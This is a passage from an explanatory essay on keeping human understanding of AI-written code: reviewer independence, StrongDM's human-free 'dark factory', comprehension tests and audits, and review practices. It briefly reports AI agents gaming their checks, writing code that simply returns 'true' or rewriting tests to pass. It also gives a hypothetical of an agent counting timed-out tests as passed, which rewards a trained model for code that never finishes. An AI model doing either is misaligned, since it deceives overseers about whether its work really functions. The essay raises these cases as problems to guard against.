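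Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of defects will both miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same ones. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so better reviewers may also be less independent of one another.

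Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. The records of the original model's reviews are also incomplete. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests (2026)* reports that public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed the code, so they can't yet settle whether using a different model helps.

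AI review is a good substitute for human review when the fault is visible in the change, the reviewer can check the change against a standard its author did not write, and a missed fault would do little damage. Better models will probably misdiagnose fewer faults. They can also read more of a project's documents, but they cannot find a requirement that nobody recorded.

### Teams without human code review

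A few teams have combined these substitutes and removed the human reviewer. Programmers call such a team a dark software factory, after robot factories that run with the lights off. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani uses "dark" to mean that only machines check a code change and nobody reads it.

The best-documented example is a three-person team at the software company StrongDM. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules, which forbid people to write code or to review it. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, founded the team with two colleagues in July 2025. They soon found that their agents passed narrow tests without doing the work. An agent might write code that simply returned "true", or rewrite the test to match its code.

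The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. It often stored them outside the code. An AI judges what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI still has room to improve.

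This design addresses several weaknesses of ordinary tests. Hidden scenarios are harder to cheat, and people still decide what the software should achieve. The imitations could introduce a new weakness, though. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, understood that agents built the imitations largely from the services' public documentation. If the real Slack does something its documentation omits, the imitation may omit it too, and the software could then pass every scenario but fail in use. A team member explained that they reduced this risk by requiring the imitations to work with popular software already written for the real services, a standard the agents did not invent.

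McCarthy's account describes how the team works but gives no rate of defects, security problems or failed changes. Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the agents, the imitated services and the simulated users, which confirms that the system existed and ran. He did not audit the code, and he was surprised that a team would build security software that managed people's access to other services this way. StrongDM has published some of its code, so outsiders could examine that part.

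The share of changes reverted did not rise at the company that doubled its pull requests, but people there still reviewed about two thirds of its changes.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not prepared for this. Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports removing people only from narrow changes with minor consequences. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, would keep people in charge of the product's purpose, structure and quality standards, and have them read code where the automatic checks are weak.

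### When code is simple or short-lived

Plenty of code does not need this much attention. A developer who writes a script to rename her holiday photographs can check the result and delete the script. Some of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources accept a shallower understanding of short-lived code for this reason.

But short-lived code can have permanent effects. One of those sources lists data deletion, database migrations, payments and logins as work that people should firmly own. A migration script, which moves records into a new arrangement, may run only once. If it merges the records of two patients with the same name and birthday, the clinic will have the faulty record long after it has deleted the script. The test is whether the team can easily notice and undo what the code did, and it applies to simple code too, since one short line can delete a database.

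### Three cases

The substitutes for a detailed mental model often change what a person has to understand, but they do not remove the need for understanding. The extent of the change depends on the work.

**An endpoint that returns database rows.** An endpoint is an address at which a program answers requests from other programs. Willison gives an endpoint that returns database rows as an example of code whose details may not matter, because a developer can try the feature, guess how it works and glance at the code to make sure. Suppose the clinic's endpoint lists its doctors and their working hours, but the agent has made it return everything in the table of doctors. It will work correctly at first, but it will expose the doctors' home telephone numbers if someone later adds them to that table. The developer should therefore know which data the endpoint returns and who can request it, but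 she can leave checking how it fetches the data to tests and an AI reviewer.

If a bank is slow to answer a payment request, the program that sent it can't determine whether the payment went through. If it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice. A common solution is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank can recognise a repeated request. An agent could easily write code that creates a new number for every attempt, so the bank would treat a retry as a new payment. That code would still pass every test in which the bank answers promptly.

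Someone has to understand a payment program's rules for charges and refunds and what it does when each step fails, which means closely following the few hundred lines of code that move the money. That person does not need to study the layout of the payment page or the inner workings of the bank's software. A daily comparison with the bank's records provides an independent check, but it reveals a double payment only after the customer has made it.

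Suppose a laboratory trains a model on programming tasks and rewards it when its code passes the tests. Some tests are slow, so an agent speeds up the training by counting any test that times out as passed. The model now earns rewards for code that never finishes. If the laboratory measures progress with the same scoring code, the scores go up and the change looks like a success. The undetected flaws that Bodkin and colleagues warn about could get into a trained model this way.

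This case needs the most detailed understanding because the usual substitutes for it are weakest here. There is no independent record, such as a bank statement, of how the model should have turned out, and Xu and colleagues point out that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. A researcher should know exactly what the model gets rewarded for, what data it learns from and whether the evaluation is independent of the training. She should read the code that determines these, and predict the effect of the change before the run so that she is suspicious of unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones. She can give less attention to code that only divides the calculations among computers, provided that a small training run gives the same result with and without it.

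## Measuring and auditing understanding

A laboratory that wants its researchers to understand the code that rewards a model needs a way to test this. At least five kinds of test could work, and each covers a different part of what a developer needs to know. The examples here use the clinic's program, which texts patients a reminder the day before an appointment.

| Test | Example | What it captures | What it misses |
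|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which of these two snippets is in your program? | Memory of the code's text | What the code is for |
| Prediction | What would happen if the program looked up appointments at midnight? | Knowledge of how the parts affect one another | The reasons for the design |
| Planted errors | Which lines did the examiner alter? | The ability to notice wrong behaviour | Rules that nobody wrote into the program |
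| Extension without an agent | Let patients choose email instead of a text. | The ability to put knowledge to use | Anything the change does not touch |
| Explanation aloud | Why does the program look up appointments in the afternoon? | Reasons, rejected options and known weaknesses | Gaps that the examiner does not ask about |

### What the tests can show

Most of these tests come from research that usually compares pieces of code to see which is easier to understand. A test that does this well may still be poor at showing which of two developers better understands the same program. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) found that researchers most often had people answer questions about a program (33 studies), work out its output (26) or summarise it (22). Oertel and colleagues checked the survey's 95 experiments and found none that tested people on their own code.

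*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 common measures of code comprehension with expert judgement. Five senior software engineers ranked eight short pieces of code by difficulty over three rounds, revising their rankings after seeing anonymous summaries of one another's views. Then 44 students did comprehension tasks on the same code, and the researchers compared the results with the experts' ranking.

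The best measure was the time students took to answer questions about what the code would do with a given input. Response times generally matched the experts' ranking better than the share of correct answers did. Students' ratings of the code and their written summaries matched it only weakly. Results from questions about syntax, such as how many loops the code contains, were almost unrelated to the ranking or even ran opposite to it.

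The estimates are rough because they rest on only eight pieces of code, and a slow answer may reflect care rather than confusion. Still, the results give examiners a reason to ask what code does before asking about its wording. They also suggest caution about the largest gap in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, which came from asking students to recognise their own snippets.

People can sometimes answer questions about a program's behaviour without understanding much. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that some tasks can be done mechanically. A developer with the gym's billing code in front of her could follow a refund line by line and get the right total without knowing why the gym gives refunds. She would find it harder to predict from memory what else would change if someone altered the refund rule.

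Examiners also need to know whether general knowledge is enough to answer their questions. They can check by giving the questions to people who have never seen the program. Balepur and colleagues gave a sample of their recall questions to two such students, who scored 38%, when guessing would give about 50%.

Oertel and colleagues had people search for planted errors partly because the task is the same for hand-written, AI-assisted and unseen code, and because a marked line is either right or wrong. But their main score is flawed because it treats finding one error the same as finding none. They divided each person's search time by the number of errors found, and used the whole search time for anyone who found none, so someone who finds one error in a minute and someone who gives up after a minute with nothing both score 60 seconds. The share of errors found, which they also report, does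 not have this problem.

Planted errors also differ from many real ones because each changes a line that was correct, while a real error can be an omission. The gym's billing function, for example, never had a rule for subtracting refunds. A developer who spots a reversed "if" condition might not notice a missing rule.

Asking a developer to extend a program is the test closest to her job, but the result also depends on her general skill and the code she starts with. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people who used agents started with more complete games, which hid some of the effect of their weaker understanding. Examiners could avoid this by giving several people the same program and the same change to make. But *Considerations and Pitfalls* points out that people may learn only as much about a program as the task requires. A developer who successfully adds a reset button has shown that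 she understands the code around it, but not necessarily the rest of the program.

Only an explanation directly shows whether someone knows the reasons for a design. Written explanations call for caution, because Arvan and colleagues got weak results with written summaries, and a vague summary can sound right. Oral explanations may be more reliable because an examiner can follow up on a vague answer, but Arvan and colleagues did not test this.

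These tests will not always agree. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) found only seven usable pieces of evidence on this, five of which indicated that common measures capture distinct aspects of comprehension and do not correlate. Consistent with this, Balepur and colleagues found a large gap in recall and none in prediction. A team should choose its test by what the person has to do. Planted errors suit a reviewer, while someone who will redesign the program should be able to explain why it was built the way it was.

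### Signals in a team's records

Testing people takes time, so teams also look for signs of poor understanding in records they already keep. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest tracking recovery time (how long a team takes to restore service after a failure) and change failure rate (the share of changes that cause a failure once in use). Developers who no longer understand a program should take longer to repair it and should break it more often.

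Recovery time and change failure rate depend on more than a team's understanding. A team that can restore the previous version with one command may recover in four minutes without anyone learning what went wrong, so its recovery time could improve while its understanding gets worse. A low change failure rate may reflect good tests, or a team that has stopped attempting difficult changes. Either figure can also worsen if the number of customers suddenly doubles.

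Review depth, such as the number of comments on each change, can give an earlier warning because it can be measured before a failure occurs. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which reviewers said that understanding the change was their main challenge, and a 2014 study in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release. But comment counts can mislead, because ten comments about variable names may show less understanding than one question about how the change handles refunds.

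A team can also count how many people know each part of a program, usually from the record of who changed it. But the person named on a change may have forgotten it, or may only have submitted an agent's work. One practitioner therefore recommends that each quarter the team find the files that change most often, identify those that came from AI, and test whether two engineers can explain each one.

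Records of people's exchanges with agents may reveal more. Bodkin and colleagues suggest measuring how concrete people's instructions are, how often they question or redirect the agent, how long they inspect its output, and how accurate the documentation is. Most of these measures are untried. They caution that stable figures do not prove good comprehension, nor do changes prove bad comprehension.

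Counting activity can be especially misleading. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were not typing for about 62% of their time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but a manager counting keystrokes would have judged them less engaged on the tasks where they fixed the defect. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, and none of these reliably distinguished the successful attempts from the others.

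One practitioner acknowledged that such metrics measure only "the infrastructure for understanding." Slower recovery and less thorough reviews have too many possible causes to show that people understand less, but they can help a team decide whom to test and on what.

### Whether people know what they do not understand

Asking people how well they understand their code would be easier than testing them, but the evidence on whether they know seems to conflict. In the experiments by Oertel and Balepur, people who rated their understanding higher tended to do better on the tests. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people were about as confident when they had missed a silent defect as when they had fixed it.

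Both results can be true because the studies asked different questions. Oertel and colleagues asked people how well they understood the code, while Dissanayake and colleagues asked how confident they were that it met all the requirements. Suppose one developer rates her understanding of a payroll program at 3 out of 5 and a colleague rates his at 5. He will probably find errors faster. But if an agent changes how the program treats unpaid leave and every test passes, both may be confident that the change is correct, because neither has seen a sign of an error. She can know that she understands the program poorly without knowing which of its results are wrong.

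The ratings were also only a rough guide. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per error, with a plausible range of 1% to 35%. Participants rated their understanding before they searched for errors, so the search could not have influenced the ratings. But all 33 rated their understanding of their hand-written code at 4 or 5, and 27 did so for their AI-assisted code. When nearly everyone gives a 4 or 5, a manager can learn little about any one developer from the rating.

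Self-ratings may work better for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing different people. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. When participants rated themselves higher than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. But participants who usually gave themselves high ratings did not reliably check more than those who usually gave themselves low ones.

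Showing participants their mistakes did not correct their confidence either. Their confidence averaged 4.17 out of 5 before they saw which of their first three solutions had failed, and 4.09 on the next silent-defect task.

Self-ratings are therefore reasonable in an anonymous survey of which parts of a program a team finds difficult, but they are poor grounds for approving a release, especially since people would have a reason to rate themselves highly if a low rating could delay it.

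### A minimum level of understanding

Even a perfect test would not settle how much understanding is enough. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that current approaches to transparency, user control, AI literacy and governance do not define what people must still understand to oversee the AI they rely on. It calls this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. As Bodkin and colleagues describe the proposal, oversight becomes empty below the threshold. Organisations would periodically check people's comprehension and correct any shortfall. People would have to answer without AI help, because otherwise they might only repeat an agent's explanation.

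*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly recommends that software log people's unaided performance over time, so that they and their organisations can see a decline coming. Such a log would be useful even without an agreed minimum score, because a fall from 80% to 55% on comparable tests would still be a warning. The tests would have to cover the particular system people work on, though, because a log of general programming ability would reveal deskilling but could miss cognitive debt.

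A single threshold of understanding for all work seems unlikely, because different jobs require different knowledge. Even within one job, oversight may get worse gradually as understanding declines. A reviewer who knows three quarters of the payroll rules will probably catch fewer mistakes than one who knows them all, but her reviews are still useful. An organisation setting a pass mark would then be deciding how many missed mistakes it can tolerate.

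### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for leading AI laboratories, called a comprehension audit. Independent examiners question the people responsible for a piece of work, as in the oral defence of a thesis. The work might be a new training recipe, a dataset, or an experiment and its conclusions, and may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

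Ideally, the auditors come from outside the laboratory and stay for months, following its plans, code and experiments. They select some work at random, and some because it is important or shows signs of a problem, such as declining review. They prepare without telling the people responsible for the work, then call a meeting at short notice. Except for work selected at random, they can skip the meeting and explain why in writing if their preparation shows that the risk is low or that the people responsible understand the work well.

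The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it. For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions, but nobody has to know everything. The required depth depends on the subject.

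| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, only as far as the industry understands them |

The paper illustrates the method with a fictional case written with an AI model. A team clearly explains how its program scores training runs and passes the best version of the model to other teams. An auditor then asks about runs that stop early, and the team leader says the program would exclude them. The code instead gives them the median score of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could be chosen as the best. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although it answered the design questions well and colleagues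 had reviewed every change. The case shows why follow-up questions might matter, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence that real auditors would find such gaps.

A team passes the audit if its understanding is adequate in every area examined. If it falls short in a less critical area, it gets a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement. It fails if it has any significant lack of understanding in an important area. The laboratory must then stop developing the work and pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. An appeal does not lift the pause. After repeated failures, the laboratory must suspend the unit's permission to release anything and withdraw the affected releases.

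A team can pass even with poor scientific judgement. In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. He can list possible causes of the strange result but can't justify leaving out the first run. He passes, with recommendations, because he knows what he did and can recognise the error. Bodkin and colleagues want a failure to mean only that people did not understand their work. This keeps the meaning of a failure clear and gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means that a pass doesn't guarantee that the conclusions are right.

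The proposal has not yet had a real-world test. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a pilot at a leading laboratory, without binding consequences.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample of a laboratory's work. Suppose that a share q of all the work would fail an audit. One randomly chosen piece of work passes with probability 1 − q, and n pieces all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a chance p of finding at least one failure, the auditors therefore need

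n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

audits, rounded up. If 10% of the work would fail and they want a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, they need ln(0.1) / ln(0.9), or 22 audits.

This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70%, the share of work they identified as failing would drop from 10% to 7%, and they would need 32 audits. The first three columns of results below match the paper's figures, and the last allows for auditors missing some failures.

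| Share that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance | 90% chance, auditors recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 | 65 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 32 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 12 |

Modest samples can thus detect a widespread loss of understanding, the main danger Bodkin and colleagues have in mind, but they give only a rough estimate of its extent. If a sample of 22 audits had no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 13%, even if the auditors made no mistakes. If it had two, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. One failure doesn't prove that the problem is widespread, since a laboratory where only 5% of the work would fail an audit has a 68% chance of at least one failure in 22 audits.

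The formula also assumes random selection and independent results. Ten audits of one team reveal less about a laboratory than ten audits of different teams, because colleagues tend to share the same gaps. Auditors who choose suspicious work should find failures sooner, but their results will exaggerate how common failures are. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want some audits to be random, and want laboratories to report those separately.

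### Cramming, cost and the missing pass mark

People who receive notice of an audit could study the work beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with short notice and unscripted follow-up questions. They also forbid punishing individuals for a poor result, which should reduce the temptation to cheat, but a team would still have a reason to cram because a failure delays its release. These measures probably work better for a large system than for a small experiment, which a capable researcher could learn in an evening.

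A researcher who understood a change in May may have forgotten it by September and be unable to explain it. Auditors are supposed to judge what she understood in May, partly from the written record, but they may be unable to tell whether she forgot it or never knew it. The distinction hardly matters for deciding whether she can supervise the system now.

The meetings would take little of a laboratory's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. The pilot would not halt any releases, but in a binding scheme a failed audit could delay a model for weeks. That delay would probably cost far more than the audit and give competing laboratories a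 reason to weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and think the best protection would be an outside requirement that applies to all laboratories.

Finding competent auditors may be harder than paying for them, because they must be independent and have as much technical expertise as the people they examine. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have this expertise, and that those that do depend on laboratories' voluntary cooperation. They suggest rotating auditors, having a board review their work and, ideally, not letting laboratories choose their own auditors. Auditors who use AI to prepare could also develop the same gaps in understanding they are looking for. Under the proposal, auditors must conduct the meeting from their own understanding, and the board checks whether they rely too much on AI.

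The most serious weakness is that the pass mark is vague. The grading rules depend on words such as "adequate", "significant" and "meaningful", which two auditors could reasonably apply differently. Bodkin and colleagues call the rules immature and expect to refine them through use. In the pilot, two auditors would grade each audit separately before comparing results, with a target of at least 90% agreement. High agreement would show that the rules are clear, but two auditors can agree on a standard that is too lenient.

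Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no problems, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit had missed that they didn't. To find out, a laboratory could borrow the idea of planted errors and send into audits some people who had no part in the work and only a day to study it, without telling the auditors who they were. The share of these people that the auditors failed would help show how well an audit detects missing understanding, and the sampling calculation could then use a measured figure instead of an assumed 70%.

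## Practices for keeping and rebuilding understanding

A comprehension audit can reveal that people don't understand their work, but somebody still has to learn it. Teams can try to learn code as they produce it, produce less at a time, record the reasons for their decisions, and share what individuals know. Researchers have tested a few of these practices in controlled experiments. Most of the others described here are recommendations from practitioners, many of which Tavantzis and colleagues collected. These recommendations show what experienced developers believe works, but not how much it helps.

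### Thinking before the code arrives

Some practitioners recommend that developers work out a solution, or at least what they expect one to look like, before they consult an AI. For example, before asking an agent to build the clinic's text reminders, a developer could write down that the program should look up the next day's appointments each afternoon. If the agent instead schedules each text when the appointment is booked, she will notice the difference and have to decide which design is better. Writing the note takes a few minutes, and it helps only if she compares it with the result.

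Others suggest that the developer write the interfaces herself and let the AI write the rest. An interface specifies what a piece of code receives and returns. To write one for refunds, she has to decide whether customers can get partial refunds and whether the code needs information about earlier refunds. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, recommends writing by hand anything that defines a system's overall shape. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “cognitive-debt”*, agrees with Zechner that developers should slow down, but is not convinced that writing by hand is the best way.

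A developer who writes only the interfaces should know how the parts connect but may not know what happens inside them. The experiments on hand-written code compared whole programs, so they don't show how much of the benefit she would keep.

Software can require people to think before it shows them an answer. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes a technique called Lead-and-Reveal, in which learners answer a question about the next step of a solution before seeing the code for it. The first version used multiple-choice questions, but after feedback from participants, the designers switched to short written answers, which an AI checks for missing details.

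### Questions before a merge

A comprehension gate comes after the code is written but before the team accepts it. In one version, at least one person must fully understand each AI-generated change before release. In another, the author must explain how the code normally works, how it can fail and why she chose that approach. Some developers have set up their agents to quiz them and block the change until they can explain it. The student in Ahmad's study who rewrote AI code before using it was in effect applying such a gate to their own work.

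In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a gate on 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned them to work by hand, with AI, or with AI and the gate. They had up to 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing university courses.

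The gate blocked each sizeable piece of AI code until the participant explained its logic. A second AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5 and accepted scores of 3 or higher. A score of 3 required explaining why the code worked, not only what it did. Participants who scored lower received guiding questions and could try again. They needed 2.4 attempts on average. Most rejected explanations just repeated the request or the names in the code.

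Everyone then lost access to AI and had 30 minutes to repair a fault the experimenter had put into their program. With this fault, a student could add a course and see it on the page, but the course vanished when the page reloaded.

| | By hand | AI without a gate | AI with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
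| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about a third to the building time, but participants still finished much sooner than those who worked by hand, and they repaired the fault nearly as often. With only 26 people in each group, the increase in the repair rate over ungated AI could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 59 percentage points.

The test also favoured the gate. The gate's standard question was how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the page keeps track of, and the planted fault was in one of these updates. Participants had therefore practised explaining what they later had to repair. A fault in an unrelated part of the program would have been a harder test. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that the interruption itself may have helped, whatever the question was. Researchers could test this by making another group wait equally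 long without explaining anything.

Despite these problems, this is the most direct evidence that a gate can preserve understanding. It comes from novices who took the test immediately afterwards, so the benefit could be smaller for experienced developers or after several months. Gates may also be unpopular, since 72% of the participants who had one initially called it annoying or an obstacle. At work, a developer in a hurry could have another chatbot write her explanation. A colleague who asks follow-up questions is probably harder to fool, but their time costs more.

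### Keeping output within the time for review

Practitioners also recommend keeping changes small and never generating more code than one can review in a sitting. Small changes are easier to undo separately, and a reviewer can keep a whole one in mind. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants had independently adopted a similar habit of prompting for smaller portions of code.

Dividing the work does not by itself reduce the total amount of reading. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

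V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive for review in a given period, L is the time each needs, and C is the time reviewers have. Suppose a team of five can spend 40 hours a week on review, and a typical change takes an hour to understand. The team can properly review 40 changes. If its agents produce 60, the reviewers must skip 20 or spend only 40 minutes on each. If they split each change into three, they have 180 changes to review, and they save time only if each takes less than a third as long.

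Less time per item can make reviews worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

A team can raise C by hiring reviewers or giving them better tools, but this may not help for long. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the available time postpones the overload by only about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). A cap on what enters review stops the load from growing. Zechner similarly recommends that developers limit the code their agents can generate each day to the amount they can review.

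Naito wrote about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work, and described the formula as an untested hypothesis. Open-source projects that accept code from strangers are in a similar position. A company has an easier solution, because it can tell its own agents to stop. The drawback is that some features have to wait even though an agent could write them today. Because lines of code are a crude measure, a team would also have to judge which changes deserve the time.

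### Recording the reasons

Many teams keep architecture decision records, short notes on what they decided, why, and what they rejected. For the clinic, one might read: "Look up tomorrow's appointments each afternoon, because patients often move them. We considered scheduling texts at booking." Practitioners also recommend listing known unusual cases and writing the record before the merge. Some teams settle for a good description on the pull request, or extract the decisions from the conversation with the agent.

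A specification sets out the goals and limits of the work, and how the team will know that it is finished. Storey recommends writing some of this as executable tests that show what a feature is for. For example, a test could check that a parent with two children gets a reminder for each appointment. If someone later limits each phone number to one text a day, the test fails, and its wording shows what the change broke.

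Records take only a few minutes to write, but they go out of date, and a wrong record can mislead a newcomer more than a missing one. Records also mainly reduce intent debt, and even good ones are not enough by themselves, as Naur's group B found.

### Spreading what individuals know

In a walkthrough, a developer explains part of the system to colleagues. Storey suggests choosing someone who did not write that part. The presenter then has to work out how it fits together, and colleagues who know more can correct her. Attending for an hour every two weeks takes each team member one of roughly 80 working hours, or just over 1%.

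Pairing takes more staff time because two people work on the same task. One practitioner recommends having developers retype a complicated AI-generated algorithm together and discuss it as they go. Another works alone and types an agent's suggested code by hand. Retyping may slow a person down enough to think, though someone can also copy a line without understanding it.

Teams can also rotate reviewers and the responsibility for each part of the program. The trade-off is that a reviewer new to the payment code, for example, will take longer and may miss more. A team can limit this risk by pairing her with the usual reviewer at first.

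Labeling AI-assisted code also helps, because it shows which code may have no author who understands it. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label such code and doesn't let an agent sign as its author.

If a team has already lost its understanding, it can hold walkthroughs of neglected code or examine a recent failure together. Some practitioners set aside time after each round of work to go over the changes that relied most on AI. Storey also proposes having an agent rebuild a feature with a different design, now that code takes little effort to produce. Comparing the versions could show developers which choices mattered. If nobody compares them, the team only has more code that it does not understand. Handing a bug back to an agent does not rebuild understanding either, and Lyu and colleagues describe it as bypassing the debt without repaying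 it.

### Maps and tours of a program

Storey has built a tool, Cognitive Tours, that combines decision records with walkthroughs. Users build a map of waypoints and label the links between them. A waypoint can be a goal, a design decision, a file, a test or an open question. Users then arrange some of the waypoints into a tour and write commentary on what to notice at each stop. A colleague can follow the tour without the author present.

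Storey and her colleagues built an earlier version of this tool about twenty years ago, but teams struggled to keep its tours up to date as the software changed. The new version uses AI to find descriptions that no longer match the code and to suggest recent work worth recording. People decide what matters and write the text, because Storey expects them to learn by doing so. The AI will draft text on request, but only after prompting the author to try writing it. By contrast, tools such as DeepWiki document a whole program automatically.

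Storey's own use of the tool shows how easily people skip this work. In one evening, she used AI to make more than 20 changes to prepare the tool for a course, and recorded none of them on her map. The next day, the tool's AI pointed out that one change contradicted an earlier decision record, so a new collaborator would have read the opposite of what the code did. Storey put off the correction for some days and found it tedious, but says it helped her when she returned to the project weeks later.

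That is one person's experience using her own tool over six months. Storey presents it as a design proposal and plans to compare human-written and AI-written tours, including the time each takes.

A graph that AI draws automatically requires less work from its users. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested one that shows a program's functions as connected boxes and highlights those an agent has just changed. They randomly assigned eight developers to use an agent with the graph and eight to use the same agent through chat alone. All the developers completed three tasks that built on one another, with 15 minutes allowed for each.

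The main comprehension scores were nearly the same, with a median of 6.0 out of 16 for the graph users and 5.5 for the others. Both groups missed most of the points on features an agent had just built for them. The graph users earned more of their points for knowing how parts were related, while the others earned more of theirs for knowing where code was. But participants could consult their interface during the test, so the graph users may have read some of those relationships off the screen.

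The clearest difference was in pace. Developers without the graph typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took about the same time throughout. Chou and colleagues think the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. This is plausible, but the study had only 16 participants, so the idea needs a larger test. An AI model also scored all the comprehension answers, and no human checked its scores. Even with the graph, all eight users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

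### Whether AI explanations teach

Many developers now ask an AI to explain the code it has produced. Willison suggests interactive explanations for parts of the code whose details matter. For refund code, this could be a small page where a developer changes a price and sees how each step alters the total. He also quotes Nathan Baschez, who asks an AI for two versions of its plan, a technical one for the agent and an entertaining essay for himself. Willison had an image model turn a code change into a comic strip, but didn't think the result was good enough to publish.

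The researcher Geoffrey Litt argues that developers need to understand an agent's work to keep taking part in it, because they need the right concepts to have ideas about what to do next. A useful standard for an explanation is therefore whether it enables the reader to suggest or question something.

Some results suggest that people can learn from an AI's explanations. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the people who learned most used the assistant to explain concepts. Among Sankaranarayanan's participants who had AI without a gate, the six who repaired the fault had asked for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for the 20 who failed. But participants chose whether to ask, so asking may not be why they succeeded. *Vibe Coding* describes features that encourage such habits, including a mode in Claude Code that leaves small but important pieces for the developer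 to write.

Storey warns that AI-written documentation can make cognitive debt harder to detect by making a team appear to understand its program when it doesn't. A team with a clear, complete guide may not realise that none of its members understand the program well enough to have written the guide themselves.

An experiment on choosing food shows that explanations can give little protection when the AI is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave suggestions and reasons, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

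Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given cognitive forcing functions, designs that push people to reason before they see or accept an answer. These participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
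| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions helped people resist wrong advice without clearly reducing their overall accuracy, but these people still did much worse than people with no AI when the AI was wrong. Forcing functions also did not significantly reduce how often people adopted a wrong suggestion for both choices together. The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations themselves misled anyone.

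A later experiment on plans was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to imagine what would happen if a crucial step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

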